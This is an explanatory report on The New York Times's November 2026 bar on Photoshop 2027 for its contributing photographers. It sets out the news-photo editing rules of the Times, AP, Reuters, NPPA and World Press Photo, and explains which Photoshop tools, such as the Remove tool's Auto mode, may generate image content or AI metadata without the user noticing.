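# The New York Times's bar on Photoshop 2027 for its contributing photographers

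## What did The New York Times tell its photographers?

In November 2026 The New York Times told its contributing photographers, the freelancers who take pictures on assignment for the newspaper, not to use Photoshop 2027 for that work. Photoshop 2027, the annual release of Adobe's image-editing program, came out the same month. The newspaper's photography editors explained in an email that some functions in the new release use generative AI, trained models that create new image content, and that a photographer may not notice. Using those functions can leave an entry in the image file that marks the photograph as AI-generated.

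Meaghan Looram, who directs photography at the paper, and Josh Haner, a deputy in the photo department, reportedly sent the email. The fullest account is in *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins*, by the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026). Graham James, a Times spokesperson, confirmed the instruction to the technology news site The Verge and the photography news site PetaPixel.

### The instruction

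The instruction covers Photoshop version 28.0.0 and subsequent updates, but only on assignments for the Times, so photographers may still use Photoshop 2027 for other clients. The editors restricted use of the software, not its installation, so several headlines were slightly inaccurate in describing a warning not to update. Both releases can be installed on the same computer. Adobe's installer removes the older release by default, but *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (anoni.net community, 2026) explains that users can turn this off, and that anyone who has already updated can reinstall the older release. Photographers may still use earlier versions if they follow the Times's picture rules, according to the Russian-language Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il in *The New York Times запретила своим фотографам использовать Photoshop 2027* (2026).

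The restriction seems to be temporary. Barlark's *Adobe Added So Much AI That The New York Times Told Photographers* (2026) includes the words "at this time", but it is weak evidence for the exact phrase because an AI model writes the site's articles. The general meaning is better supported. The photographer Marco Secchi wrote in *The New York Times tells photographers to avoid Photoshop 2027* (2026) that the release was ruled out "for now", and Brinsa described the restriction in similar terms. None of these accounts gives an end date or a condition for lifting it. The restriction also covers subsequent updates, so if Adobe changed the functions that worry the Times, presumably through an update to version 28, contributing photographers would still have to wait for the photo department to allow it.

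The Times had already told its freelancers to keep generative AI out of their work. In May 2026 it emailed them what it called a "periodic reminder" of its policy that writing and visuals "must be the product of human creativity and craft", as Harrison Dupré reported in *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers*. The reminder followed a run of embarrassments at the paper, including a correction to an article by the Canada bureau chief that had contained an AI-fabricated quotation, according to Arab News in *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026). The November email added a restriction on a particular tool that might lead a photographer to break the existing rule without meaning to.

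### How the email became public

News sites learned of the instruction from a post on Threads, Meta's text-based social network. The Times did not announce it. Andrew Deck (2026), in *The New York Times prohibits Adobe Photoshop 2027 for freelance photographers*, pointed readers of the journalism site Nieman Lab to the post at 9:55 a.m. Eastern time on Tuesday 24 November. Emma Roth at The Verge and PetaPixel covered the instruction the same day.

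Two days later, the technology forum Slashdot published an extract from Roth's report, in *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026). Its introduction quotes two phrases from the email and links to an image attached to the Threads post. The image is probably a screenshot of the email, which would explain why the same phrases appear in so many accounts.

The poster's identity is uncertain. Deck credited "Peter Barker", but the account's handle is @peterbaker, and the link on Slashdot leads to the same handle, so "Barker" is probably a slip for "Baker". A well-known White House correspondent of the Times is also called Peter Baker, but neither Deck nor Slashdot connects him with the account. Neither says whether the poster received the email as a contributing photographer.

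The email's exact date is uncertain, but it is safest to say that the Times sent it in November, by the morning of the 24th. Barlark dates it to Tuesday, 24 November, but that may be the date of the first news reports. If the Times sent it that day, the email must have reached Threads and come to Deck's attention before ten in the morning. That is possible, but a date a day or more earlier fits at least as well.

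### An unnoticed edit and an unwanted record

Coverage of the email has treated two separate worries as one. The first is that a function might change the picture without the photographer noticing. The second is that using a function might add an entry to the file marking the photograph as AI-generated, regardless of the size of the change.

Some outlets emphasized the risk that AI could change the picture itself. The trade magazine Editor & Publisher, in *New York Times tells photographers to avoid latest Photoshop over AI concerns*, opened with AI features that "could affect images without users realizing it" and then discussed the metadata. Guyot (2026), in *Trop d'IA dans Photoshop 2027 ?* on the French site Clubic, attributed the restriction to AI tools that can blur the line between retouching and invention. Roth's report in The Verge, as extracted on Slashdot, instead emphasized the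 file's metadata, saying the restriction is meant to keep AI tags from "inadvertently appearing" in the paper's photos.

An editor who checks only the metadata could object to a harmless edit and pass a false picture. If a photographer uses a generative function to remove a speck of dust from an empty sky, a model makes up a few pixels without changing anyone's understanding of the event, yet the file may carry the same kind of entry as a much heavier edit. If the function instead invents a face in a crowd, and the file loses its metadata on the way to a reader, the picture is false and nothing in the file shows it.

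Looram and Haner wrote in the email that some functions use generative AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users", and that using them "can result in metadata identifying photographs as AI-generated". This published wording most directly supports the worry about the file's metadata. Neither phrase states that a function has altered a scene, or that Looram and Haner expect one to.

The worry about the picture is a fair inference from the first phrase. A generative function creates image content, and the Times forbids photographers to add, remove or move things in a news picture. A photographer who unknowingly uses such a function may break this rule whether or not the file records the use. Secchi wrote that a picture editor ought to be able to ask what he changed and "get a straight answer", which becomes difficult when the software makes a choice that the photographer did not know about.

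The Times probably does not object to all records of editing. Brinsa points out that the newspaper's parent company helped found the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that also involves Adobe and Twitter and develops ways to show an image's origin and editing history. In 2021 the paper's research and development team built a prototype that traced a news photograph from the camera through Photoshop to publication. PetaPixel reported that the paper still supports this kind of metadata. Brinsa concludes that the Times fears a record with the wrong content, and the wording of the email fits that conclusion.

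The accounts differ on the scope of the complaint. Slashdot's introduction attributes the unnoticed behaviour to Photoshop's "new AI features" in general, while Brinsa and the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, 自由時報, in *《紐約時報》禁特約攝影師使用Photoshop 2027，憂新聞照片遭標記為AI生成* (2026), write specifically of generative AI. The narrower version is probably accurate, since it also matches the explanation in the Spanish design magazine Gràffica's *¿Por qué The New York Times ha prohibido a sus fotógrafos utilizar* (2026). Many Photoshop functions use AI without generating anything, and nothing in the email suggests that the Times objects to those.

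### Open questions in early December

Looram and Haner did not name the functions they had in mind, and the Times had not done so by the time Brinsa wrote on 2 December. Photoshop 2027 can edit a picture from a typed instruction, relight a scene, recompose an image and enlarge it, and its Remove tool now takes out an object's shadow and reflection along with the object. The words "may not be apparent" do not fit typed instructions well, because a photographer who types one would almost certainly know that a model is involved. They fit better with a familiar tool that can now work in a new way, but this is a guess. Brinsa discusses the Remove tool at length but says he is not suggesting it prompted the decision.

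Nobody has pointed to a Times photograph that one of these functions altered, or to one that wrongly carried an AI entry, and Brinsa describes the decision as a precaution. The editors may have privately known of such a photograph, but the news reports of James's confirmation do not mention one.

The reports mention only contributing photographers, so it is unclear whether the paper's staff photographers received the same instruction. In an earlier ethics memo, which Pugliese reproduced in a newsletter, the Times said that readers do not distinguish freelancers from staff, so it expects outside contributors to meet staff standards "as far as possible". This suggests a common standard, but holding freelancers to staff standards does not by itself apply freelancers' restrictions to staff. Arab News reported in May that in-house journalists have separate guidelines and a set of approved generative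 tools. The Times might have sent its staff an identical message, or it might manage the software on their computers directly.

Adobe has not publicly answered the Times, as far as the coverage shows. The company had not replied to The Verge's questions when Roth's report appeared on 24 November, and 自由時報 and NEWSru.co.il both reported the next day that it had made no comment. On 26 November the design site Creative Bloq published Foley's *After the NYT Photoshop ban, there's an obvious way for Adobe* (2026), on how the company could recover trust, with the subheading "But will it give us the switch?" On 4 December the anoni.net community reported no later answer from Adobe and described the restriction as still in force. Adobe's help page on how its programs label AI content is a general explanation of its policy for all users, not a reply to the newspaper.

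### Versions, AI features and records

Adobe names each annual release of Photoshop after the coming year and gives it a version number. Photoshop 2026 has version numbers that begin with 27, and Photoshop 2027, released in November 2026, has numbers that begin with 28. Smaller updates between annual releases raise the number after the point. A photographer can therefore check the program's information screen to see whether a rule about "28.0.0 and subsequent updates" applies.

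Adobe divides the AI in its programs into two kinds. A generative AI tool uses a trained model to create new image content. If a photographer removes a parked car from a street, for example, the tool makes up road and kerb to fill the gap. A traditional AI feature, as Adobe calls it, creates no such content. It might find the outline of a person so that the photographer can brighten the face.

According to the anoni.net community's summary of Adobe's help page, only generative tools trigger the company's automatic labelling. In an extract from The Verge on Slashdot, Roth reported that it is not always clear which tools use AI, and that even older ones, such as automated selection, "may now be considered part of the AI suite". The two statements are compatible, because a selection tool can use AI without generating anything. But Roth also wrote that this uncertainty can lead to photos with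 AI metadata, which, on Adobe's account, a selection alone should not add.

Metadata is information that an image file stores alongside the picture. It typically includes when the photograph was taken and the camera and software used. It is not visible in the photograph, but a suitable program can read it, and so can a social media platform that receives the file.

C2PA is an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity for recording where a file came from and how it was edited. A program that follows the standard adds this information to the file as signed metadata, without changing the picture. These records are publicly called Content Credentials. Photoshop also uses that name for an optional setting that records a fuller editing history, so a photographer who has turned the setting off may reasonably but wrongly believe that the file contains no C2PA data.

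The Times is concerned about AI records, the part of a file's C2PA metadata that marks content as created or modified by generative AI. Adobe began adding these records automatically across its programs in August 2026, three months before the email. A record can include the program and model, the time of use, and whether AI generated the whole image or only modified it. The email's phrase "identifying photographs as AI-generated" doesn't distinguish between the two. By Adobe's description, a real photograph with one generative repair should be marked as modified. It is unclear whether Looram and Haner used "AI-generated" loosely for both cases or had seen files marked as entirely generated.

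Adobe writes the AI record but, as Brinsa notes, adds no visible label, which is the wording or icon that a platform shows to viewers. The platform that receives the file decides whether to show a label and how to word it. A photograph can therefore carry an AI record for months without any reader knowing, then get a public label when someone uploads the file to a site that checks for such records.

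## What edits do news organizations allow in a photograph?

A news photographer may crop a picture, make modest changes to its brightness and colour, and clean up marks left by dust on the camera's sensor. Adding anything to the scene or removing anything from it breaks the rules almost everywhere. The Times, the major photo agencies and the main photojournalism bodies agree on these rules, and most of them wrote them down long before image editors could generate imagery. Some of their newer rules on AI forbid a kind of tool, regardless of what it does to the picture. To follow those, a photographer has to know how the software works, because comparing the edited picture with the original is no longer enough.

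### The Times's rules

In June 2025 the Times published an explanation of its approach to photography and AI. It said it does not "retouch or digitally manipulate" photographs but may make "minimal adjustments to color" to reproduce the image accurately, according to Roth's report as excerpted on Slashdot. Brinsa sums up the paper's AI policy as two rules: it does not use generative AI on news photographs, and it tells readers about any use of AI. The disclosure rule presumably matters most for illustrations and other material, since telling readers about a forbidden edit would not make it acceptable.

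The Times's ban on manipulation is much older than its bar on Photoshop 2027. The ethics writer Kip Currier quotes the paper's guidelines from a December 2015 column by its public editor, who dealt with readers' complaints. The guidelines required images of real events to be "genuine in every way". Photographers could not add, rearrange, reverse, distort or remove people or objects, except by cropping the edges of the frame. They could adjust colour or grey tones only as much as needed for clear and accurate reproduction. The guidelines described these changes as similar to dodging and burning, which lighten or darken parts of a print in the darkroom.

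The Times probably allows photographers to remove specks of sensor dust, though neither the 2015 passage nor the phrases from 2025 mention it. A rule against retouching, taken literally, would forbid this, but the guidelines concern things removed "from a scene", and the dust is inside the camera.

### What the other codes allow and forbid

The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, set out its position in a 1990 memo, when newsrooms were moving from chemical darkrooms to computers. The memo, published by Nieman Reports, allowed cropping, dodging and burning, limited retouching to dust and scratches, and banned any change to a photograph's content. According to *Detecting the Truth in Photos*, a Nieman Reports essay from inside the agency, the AP's code still treats cropping, dodging and burning as acceptable minor adjustments.

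The later code, which Poynter (2011) reproduced, is more specific about software. AP photographers may not digitally add or subtract any element, or obscure a person's face or identity. They may use the cloning tool, which copies pixels from one part of a picture to another, only to cover sensor dust or scratches on scanned film and prints.

Reuters gives its photographers similar instructions in its journalism handbook. Photographers may crop a picture and balance its tone and colour, but may not add to or delete from the subject matter, or lighten, darken or blur the picture excessively. The guidance predates generative tools, so it doesn't name them, but using one to put a new object into a picture would still break the rule against additions.

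The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), the American professional body, considers it wrong to alter a photograph's content in any way that deceives the public. Its statement, reprinted in RTDNA's *Guidelines for Digital Manipulation*, also treats altering the editorial content "in any degree" as a breach. These tests differ slightly. Removing a drinks can from the edge of a portrait might not deceive anyone about anything important, but it would still fail the second test if the can counts as editorial content.

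World Press Photo, which runs a leading international photojournalism contest, has the most detailed rules of the group. Its 2026 contest rules, in *What counts as manipulation*, forbid adding, rearranging, reversing, distorting or removing people or objects, as the Times's guidelines do. They allow cropping and the removal of sensor dust or scratches on scanned negatives. They also give examples from pictures excluded in earlier years. Some entrants had removed marks on a person's body, small objects, shadows and spots of reflected light. Others had cloned in highlights, painted in details, or copied material along the border to allow a neater crop.

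The organizations disagree about some small edits. Getty Images lets photographers remove red eye, the effect of a flash reflecting off the retina, according to The Conversation's *How news organisations decide whether a photo is too edited*. The AP forbids it. A photographer who supplies several clients therefore can't assume that they all allow the same edits.

Many organizations have no written photo rules. Campbell (2014) surveyed the industry for World Press Photo in *Integrity of the Image* and found that formal codes were most common in North America. He obtained only two written policies from organizations elsewhere. He still found broad agreement that changing content was unacceptable and limited adjustments were fine, but editors had more trouble saying when an adjustment becomes excessive.

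### Rules on generative AI

The AP extended its existing rule to generative AI in August 2023, when Amanda Barrett told staff in *Standards around generative AI* not to use it to add or subtract elements of a photograph. The agency also said it would not transmit AI-generated images that it suspected of being false depictions of reality. It could still use an AI-generated illustration if the illustration was the subject of a story and the caption clearly labelled it. The AP updated its AI standards in October 2026 (White, *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI*, 2026), so this wording may no longer be current.

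World Press Photo automatically disqualifies any entry that uses generative fill, which replaces a chosen part of a picture with content from an AI model. Its *Frequently asked questions* repeats this rule for the 2027 contest, which opened for entries on 1 December 2026.

The difference in wording matters even when a photographer uses a generative tool to remove a speck of sensor dust from an empty sky. This arguably does not break the AP's 2023 rule, because the speck is not an element of the scene. It would disqualify a World Press Photo entry if the tool counts as generative fill, and it would break the Times's rule as Brinsa describes it, because that rule has no exception for harmless results.

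The NPPA's statement dates from the early years of digital editing and does not specifically address AI. Some NPPA members joined a working group with World Press Photo, the photographers' cooperative Magnum and others to write ethical standards for AI image generators. The group concluded that generative AI tools cannot create photographs. World Press Photo later clarified that it had not consulted these partners about its contest rules, so those rules are poor evidence of the NPPA's view on particular tools.

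Noise reduction is harder to classify. Noise is the random speckling in pictures taken in poor light, and AI noise reduction uses a trained model to estimate how the picture would look without it. World Press Photo may accept limited use, along with automatic colour adjustments and AI tools that select an object for local changes. The tool must not add new information, remove information that the camera captured, or significantly change the image as a whole. The organizers and the jury decide how much change is acceptable.

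World Press Photo rejects AI upscaling, which enlarges a picture by adding pixels that the camera never recorded. It names Adobe's Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI as breaches, and explains that such tools use generative models that introduce new information. It treats upscaling more strictly than noise reduction, although the technical difference is not very large. Both use a model to estimate what the sensor failed to record. Noise reduction usually requires less estimation because it starts with a measurement for every pixel, however poor, but a heavy setting can smooth away real texture or replace it with plausible detail that wasn't in the scene.

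The AP's 2023 guidance does not mention noise reduction or upscaling, so an AP photographer would have to decide whether sharper eyelashes in an enlarged face count as added elements. They may well count if the AI model generated lashes the camera did not resolve.

### Why adjusting tone differs from changing content

News organizations present photographs as evidence of what was in front of the camera. A viewer can use one to check how many people stood in a square or whether a soldier was holding a weapon. Brightening the whole picture changes neither and may make both easier to see, but adding a person or erasing the weapon gives the viewer false information.

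Photographers may remove dust spots because a speck on the sensor is a fault in the recording, and removing it brings the picture closer to the scene. World Press Photo treats removing a shadow on the ground as manipulation, even if the photographer finds the shadow ugly, because it was part of the scene.

Cropping is a more awkward case because it removes people and objects, and a tight crop can mislead badly. A street with twenty protesters can look packed if the empty pavement is cropped out. But every photograph leaves something out, and a photographer could have taken much the same picture by standing closer. Because cropping adds nothing and leaves the remaining things in their real places, an editor has to use the context and the caption to judge whether a crop is dishonest.

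Adjusting a photograph's tone can also change its content. Darkening a background until a bystander disappears removes the bystander as effectively as using a cloning tool. World Press Photo therefore bars changes to contrast or colour that obscure or eliminate information, and colour changes that move far from the original hues.

World Press Photo's *Why manipulation matters* explains that forensic analysts compare entries with the original camera files. If they find that an entrant has added or removed something, the organization excludes the entry. If they find heavy toning, the jury discusses whether it went too far. This division is sensible because whether a person is missing from a crowd is normally a question of fact, while how much a photographer may darken a sky is a matter of degree.

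### How strictly agencies enforce the rules

In January 2014 the AP "severed ties" with Narciso Contreras, a Pulitzer Prize-winning freelancer who had altered a picture from Syria, according to the Canadian journalism site J-Source. The previous September, Contreras had photographed a rebel fighter taking cover, and a colleague's video camera was visible in the lower left corner. He covered the camera with pixels copied from elsewhere in the picture.

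The edit did not change what the fighter was doing, and the AP acknowledged that the corner had little news value. The agency still removed all of the photographer's pictures from its public archive. It checked nearly 500 of them and found no other alterations. This is strong evidence that the AP applies its rule to removing something from a picture, whether or not that misleads anyone about the news.

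In 2011, the AP stopped working with a freelancer over an even smaller edit. He had used the cloning tool to hide his own shadow in a picture of children playing football. In a memo that Poynter published, Santiago Lyon, then the AP's director of photography, said the agency reacts "decisively and vigorously" to such damage to its reputation.

Agencies apply the same standard to pictures supplied by others. On 10 March 2024 Kensington Palace released a photograph of the Princess of Wales with her three children, her first official picture since her surgery that January. The AP, Reuters, Agence France-Presse (AFP) and Getty distributed it, then told clients within hours to stop using it. Their editors had noticed inconsistencies in the image. The clearest was around Princess Charlotte's left hand and sleeve, where part of her cardigan did not line up.

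The princess apologized the next day and said she sometimes experimented with editing. She did not explain which parts she had changed, and the palace did not release the original, so outsiders can see the faults but cannot be sure which edits caused them. AFP's news director later said that the agency no longer considered the palace a trusted source. The picture was withdrawn because the editing went beyond what agencies accept, even in a family portrait. As The Conversation pointed out, the withdrawal did not mean that the picture was fake or AI-generated.

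All three people edited on purpose, so their cases are weaker evidence of how an agency would treat a photographer who unknowingly used a generative model while cleaning up some dust. An editor might well be lenient the first time. But the written rules make little allowance for ignorance, and World Press Photo's disqualification is automatic even if the photographer didn't know.

### Routine edits that may now use a generative model

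An honest photographer is probably most likely to break a rule unknowingly when removing dust. The AP and World Press Photo explicitly allow dust removal, photographers have done it for decades, and a good repair looks the same whichever method produced it. According to Brinsa, the automatic mode of Photoshop's Remove tool may use a generative method without the photographer selecting it.

Avoiding the problem takes some knowledge of the software. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* reports that a moderator on Adobe's forum advised users of Lightroom, the company's other photo editor, to use the non-generative Heal tool for small repairs. The advice may not apply to Photoshop 2027.

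Enlarging a picture is another way photographers are likely to break the rules by accident. A photographer who was too far from the action may crop tightly and then enlarge the result for print. Older software enlarges by averaging neighbouring pixels, which makes the picture soft. An AI enlarger produces a sharper picture by making up detail. The photographer may think of this as a change of size, but World Press Photo would regard the picture as altered.

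Noise reduction carries less risk under the written rules, but it can affect whether people believe a picture. TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* reports that in March 2026 accounts on X accused the Times of using AI to manipulate a photograph of a huge crowd in Tehran. One post cited the "uniform noise texture" across the crowd. The Times defended the picture. Noise reduction can produce an even texture in a real photograph, so heavy use could give critics a reason to doubt it.

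Straightening a tilted horizon rotates the picture and leaves empty triangles at its corners, which the photographer can crop away or let the software fill. Filling them adds scenery that the camera did not record. World Press Photo already forbade copying border material to fill such corners, so the edit would break its rules with or without AI.

Ordinary toning is safer than relighting a scene because brightening an area creates no new content, even if an AI tool selects the area. Relighting can look like toning, but a model may have to redraw shadows and highlights to match a light that wasn't there.

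## Which Photoshop tools generate new image content, and can a user tell?

A photographer can usually tell when Photoshop is about to generate image content, because most such tools take a typed instruction or have "generative" in their names. The Remove tool is the main exception. In its Auto mode, the software determines whether a repair needs a generative model, and the photographer sees only a menu setting indicating that it may use one. A few other tools are hard to classify because Adobe's descriptions do not explain how they work.

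### How three kinds of edit change pixels

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with a number for red, green and blue. In a typical finished picture these numbers run from 0 to 255.

A tonal adjustment applies a formula to each pixel's existing values, based on a setting the photographer chooses, such as more exposure. If the formula multiplies every value by 1.25, a pixel with values of 96, 128 and 160 becomes 120, 160 and 200. Some controls also take neighbouring pixels into account, but they still start from what the camera recorded at that point. Photoshop's recent Light adjustment layer makes tonal adjustments with six sliders for exposure, contrast and similar qualities. It needs no AI, as Nace explains in *How to Use the New Light Adjustment Layer in Photoshop* (2026).

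In cloning, the photographer picks a source area and paints over the fault, and the software copies the source pixels there. Healing also copies pixels, but shifts their colour and brightness to match the surroundings, which makes the join harder to see. Content-aware tools automatically search the picture for suitable source areas. Most older retouching tools reuse nearby pixels in one of these ways, according to Digital Camera World's *Discover the new AI-powered Remove tool in Lightroom and Adobe Camera Raw* (2024).

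Generative fill creates new pixels in an area the photographer marks, called a mask. The photographer may also type a description of what should go there. A model trained on many images produces content that fits the surroundings, and the software blends it in. Most such models start from random noise and refine it in steps, so the same request can give a different result each time. A good result looks plausible, but the model's only information about what was really behind the mask comes from the rest of the picture.

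### A dust spot on a sky and on a face

Suppose a speck on the sensor blocks a fifth of the light over a small patch of clear sky. The surrounding sky has red, green and blue values of 120, 160 and 200, and the patch has 96, 128 and 160. Multiplying the patch's values by 1.25 restores the sky exactly. Cloning copies nearby sky, which might have values of 121, 160 and 199, and a generative model might produce 119, 161 and 200. Unless the speck covered something like a distant bird, no reader could see the difference, because the surrounding sky is a very good guide to the missing part.

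Brightening still works if the same spot covers the left eye of someone in a crowd, because four-fifths of the light from the eye reached the sensor. If the speck had blocked nearly all of that light, brightening would produce only a murky patch, and the photographer would see that the repair had failed.

Cloning is riskier over an eye. Cloning skin from the cheek would leave the face without an eye, and a copy of the other eye would probably look wrong. The photographer would have a fair chance of noticing either mistake.

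A generative model would probably draw a convincing eye, but the eye might be open when the person was blinking, or turned towards a speaker the person was ignoring. In *Adobe expands Photoshop with beta AI assisted editor*, Mitchell (2026) reported that Photoshop's masked AI edits can open a person's closed eyes. If the spot covered most of the face, the model might invent someone who was not there. The photographer may never have seen that face clearly, and so would have little reason to doubt the result.

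For small areas such as sensor spots, Adobe's *Generative Remove* recommends the standard Heal and Clone tools in Lightroom and in Camera Raw, the company's program for processing unedited camera files.

### What version 28.0 added

Seven of the additions in Adobe's release notes of 10 November (Adobe, 2026) concern AI editing of photographs, but three of these had already appeared in some form in Photoshop 2026.

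| Feature | What it does in version 28.0 | First appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Relight | Adds up to three light sources and adjusts their position, colour, intensity and diffusion | 28.0 |
| Generative restyle | Turns the result of a typed instruction into a layer with sliders for the strength of the effect | 28.0 |
| Removal of related elements | Takes out an object's shadow, reflection, ripples or smoke along with the object | 28.0 for Photoshop's Remove tool |
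| Generative Recompose | Moves subjects and adapts the background to fit a new picture shape | 28.0 |
| AI Assisted Editor | Offers a simpler workspace built around typed instructions and AI tools | 27.10, August 2026, as a beta |
| Prompt to edit | Changes a whole picture from a typed instruction and offers variations | 27.10, August 2026 |
| Generative Upscale | Enlarges a picture and adds detail, now with a model called Firefly Upscaler 2 | 27.0, October 2025 |

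Generative Recompose is the tool most obviously unsuitable for news. To turn a wide picture into an upright one, it can move two people closer together and make up the background around them. A photographer is unlikely to do this by accident, because the tool has its own dialog and a name that describes the result.

Removing related elements along with an object, such as its shadow, fixes an old fault in Adobe's software. CreativePro's *Tidying Up a Photo with the Remove Tool in Photoshop* explains that earlier versions of the Remove tool sometimes invented a new object to match a shadow the user had left behind. Removing the shadow too gives a cleaner picture, but it also removes a clue that something is missing. Camera Raw's object detection already included shadows and water reflections, according to Adobe's *Remove objects from a photo*.

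Relight is harder to assess. Adobe (2026) describes its controls on a summary page published the same day as the release notes, but does not say in either document whether the tool uses a generative model to produce the result. Adobe also calls Relight's edits "nondestructive", which means only that the user can undo them later. Relight's name is easy to confuse with that of the Light adjustment layer, which arrived in August and only recalculates tones.

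Photoshop 2026 gained other generative functions before the Times's email. Version 27.6, which PetaPixel's *Adobe’s Latest Photoshop and Lightroom Updates Focus on Speed* (2026) dates to April, added ways to remove reflections from pictures taken through glass and to rotate an object within a picture. In September, version 27.11 added GPT Image 2, an OpenAI model that generates and edits pictures from typed instructions.

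### Editing by typed instruction

The AI Assisted Editor replaces the layers and adjustment tools with a layout based on a prompt box. Adobe now calls the traditional workspace the Pro Editor, and users can switch between the two. In *Who is Photoshop for now?*, the photographer Dewis compared the August version to having Firefly, Adobe's generative AI service, inside Photoshop.

The new workspace groups very different operations together. In August, Digital Camera World listed background removal, generative fill, generative expand and the Remove tool among the workspace's features. Background removal can work by finding an outline and hiding everything outside it, while generative expand generates new scenery beyond the edge of the frame. A photographer who thinks of them all as "AI tools" could easily miss this difference.

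Prompt to edit also works in the ordinary workspace, through the Contextual Task Bar, a floating strip of buttons that usually sits below the picture. According to *Adobe releases Photoshop 27.10* (Thacker, 2026), Prompt to edit uses Photoshop's existing AI tools. Adobe (2026) said in its August notes that users can describe an edit without choosing a tool.

An instruction that applies to the whole picture can change more than the photographer asked for. When Dewis asked for a change such as added weather, Photoshop generated an entire new layer, often softer than the camera file. Faces could change slightly and perspective could shift, so the new layer no longer lined up with the original. The exposure slider cannot redraw a face, but a typed request to brighten a picture might cause similar changes if Photoshop handles it the same way.

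The loss of sharpness may come partly from the low resolution of the model's output. Adobe says in its generative AI FAQ that Firefly returns images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, far smaller than most camera files. That figure may be out of date, because the FAQ also says all generative features need an internet connection, which stopped being true in May 2026.

### The Remove tool's three modes

The Remove tool deletes whatever the user paints over or circles, then fills the gap. Adobe released it in 2023, and it used AI from the start, according to PetaPixel's *Photoshop Now Automatically Removes All Those Pesky Distractions*. At first it built the fill by reusing other parts of the picture. In October 2024, Photoshop 26.0 added Adobe's Firefly model, which can create new detail, and a menu for choosing whether to use it.

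Adobe's *Replace distractions with Remove tool* lists three menu settings: "Generative AI on", "Generative AI off" and "Auto (May use generative AI)".

With generative AI off, Photoshop's Remove tool fills the gap using methods similar to those of the older content-aware tools. These work well on simple, repeating backgrounds but can give poor results on complex textures and edges, as Dewis notes in *Photoshop's NEW On-Device AI Remove Tool*. This setting does not guarantee a faithful picture. One user of the 2024 test version told Adobe that the tool had still added an unwanted object.

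When generative AI is on, a model makes the new pixels. In April 2025, Adobe introduced a model built specifically for removal in a test version. Adobe promised "fewer added objects" in *Remove Button/Tool* (2025), so the previous model had evidently been adding objects to gaps that users wanted empty. The new model works in both the "on" and Auto settings.

In Auto mode, the Remove Tool analyses the picture and picks from several technologies, according to Adobe's *Generative AI in the Remove Tool for Photoshop (Beta)*. CreativePro says that Photoshop switches to generative AI when the area is large or difficult. Neither source gives a threshold, so a photographer can't work out in advance which method Photoshop will use for a given repair.

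If CreativePro is right, Auto is more likely to use a generative model where invented content would do the most harm. It can probably fill a small speck on a plain sky from nearby pixels, but a spot over a face in a crowd is more likely to get a generative repair because its surroundings are complicated. CreativePro recommends Auto and advises against turning generative AI off, which is reasonable advice for someone tidying a holiday picture but unsuitable for a news photographer.

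### Generative removal without the internet

Until May 2026, the tool's generative option ran only on Adobe's servers, so a photographer working offline could be sure that a removal had not used it. Version 27.7 ended that certainty by letting users download a generative model and run it on their own computers. The download is about 4 gigabytes, according to *Release Notes* (CShubert, 2026), a post by Photoshop's product manager.

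Users are unlikely to install the on-device option without knowing, because they have to choose it and download the model. It also needs a powerful computer. Adobe asks for at least 14 gigabytes of video memory on an Nvidia graphics card, and Dewis says a Mac needs an M1 Pro chip or later and 24 gigabytes of memory. Version 28.0 extended the option to some Windows computers with Arm processors.

Some advice written before May is now misleading. CreativePro describes Auto as choosing between on-device processing and generative AI in the cloud, which suggests that on-device edits are not generative. A photographer who has downloaded the model can no longer assume that.

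### The default setting

Adobe's November release notes do not give a default mode for the Remove tool in version 28.0 or mention a change to the default. Adobe's help page for the tool lists the three modes without identifying the default.

The best evidence comes from the 2024 test version, in which Auto was the default for anyone who had accepted the Firefly terms of use, and generative AI was off for anyone who had declined them. Another Adobe help page also links the setting to those terms. Many photographers will have accepted them to try another feature, perhaps years ago, so Auto is probably the most common starting point. But this is an inference from earlier versions, and a photographer who needs to be certain can check the menu.

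### Sorting the tools a news photographer might use

Select Subject finds the outline of a person or object and does not generate image content. BMCC OpenLab's *AI-Assisted Tools in Photoshop* lists subject selection among the tools that help with part of an edit. Many of these tools can run either on the user's computer or on Adobe's servers, so a tool that uses a server is not necessarily generative. After selecting a person, the photographer can make a tonal adjustment, such as brightening them, or go further and replace them.

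Enhance Edge, which arrived in September, is a less clear case because Adobe does not say in its notes whether the tool counts as generative. It refines a selection around hair or fur and removes unwanted colour from the edges, using what Adobe calls "RGBA diffusion". Diffusion is also the usual name for the method many image generators use to turn noise into a picture. News photographers rarely need Enhance Edge, because its main use is placing a cut-out subject on a different background.

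Generative Upscale, like other AI enlargers, has to make up some of the detail in the enlarged image, although Adobe says the new model can "preserve faces, textures, and other fine details". The release notes also list a fix for a crash during "face enhancement" in this function. A photographer enlarging a distant face should be especially careful with it.

Two different tools are called Denoise. One is a Photoshop filter that uses a model from the software company Topaz Labs, and Adobe describes it as a generative AI filter. The other is an adjustment in Camera Raw. The November release notes mention it only in connection with faults and don't explain how it works. If a photographer reports only having "used Denoise", an editor can't tell which tool it was.

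The method behind Camera Raw's blemish removal is also undocumented. The tool clears spots from skin while keeping the texture, and distinguishes temporary marks from permanent ones such as moles. Fstoppers' *Photoshop's New Blemish Tool Keeps Skin Texture Intact* explains its controls in detail but does not say whether it copies skin or generates it. Removing a mark from someone's face would break World Press Photo's rules by either method, so the difference hardly matters for news.

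The Remove tools in Photoshop and Camera Raw may or may not use generative AI, depending on their settings. The choice is simpler in Camera Raw than in Photoshop. Adobe's *Repair images with the Remove tool in Camera Raw* (2024) says the user turns on generative AI with a checkbox, and otherwise the tool samples another part of the same picture.

### What the screen shows during an edit

Generative Fill has several signs that it uses a model. The user selects an area, can type a description, and presses a button marked Generate. Photoshop then offers three versions and puts the result on a separate Generative Layer. It also charges a generative credit, Adobe's unit for metering the use of its models. Dewis says that for edits by typed instruction, Photoshop shows the cost before the user commits.

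The Remove tool gives fewer signs. It needs no description, and Adobe does not charge credits for it, so the user's balance stays the same whether or not a model made the fill. The words "May use generative AI" appear in the Mode menu, which is in a settings bar away from the area the photographer is repairing. Adobe's instructions for the tool don't mention a message showing which method Auto chose. A list of translation fixes in the November release notes gives the progress message as "Removing area...", which would fit both methods.

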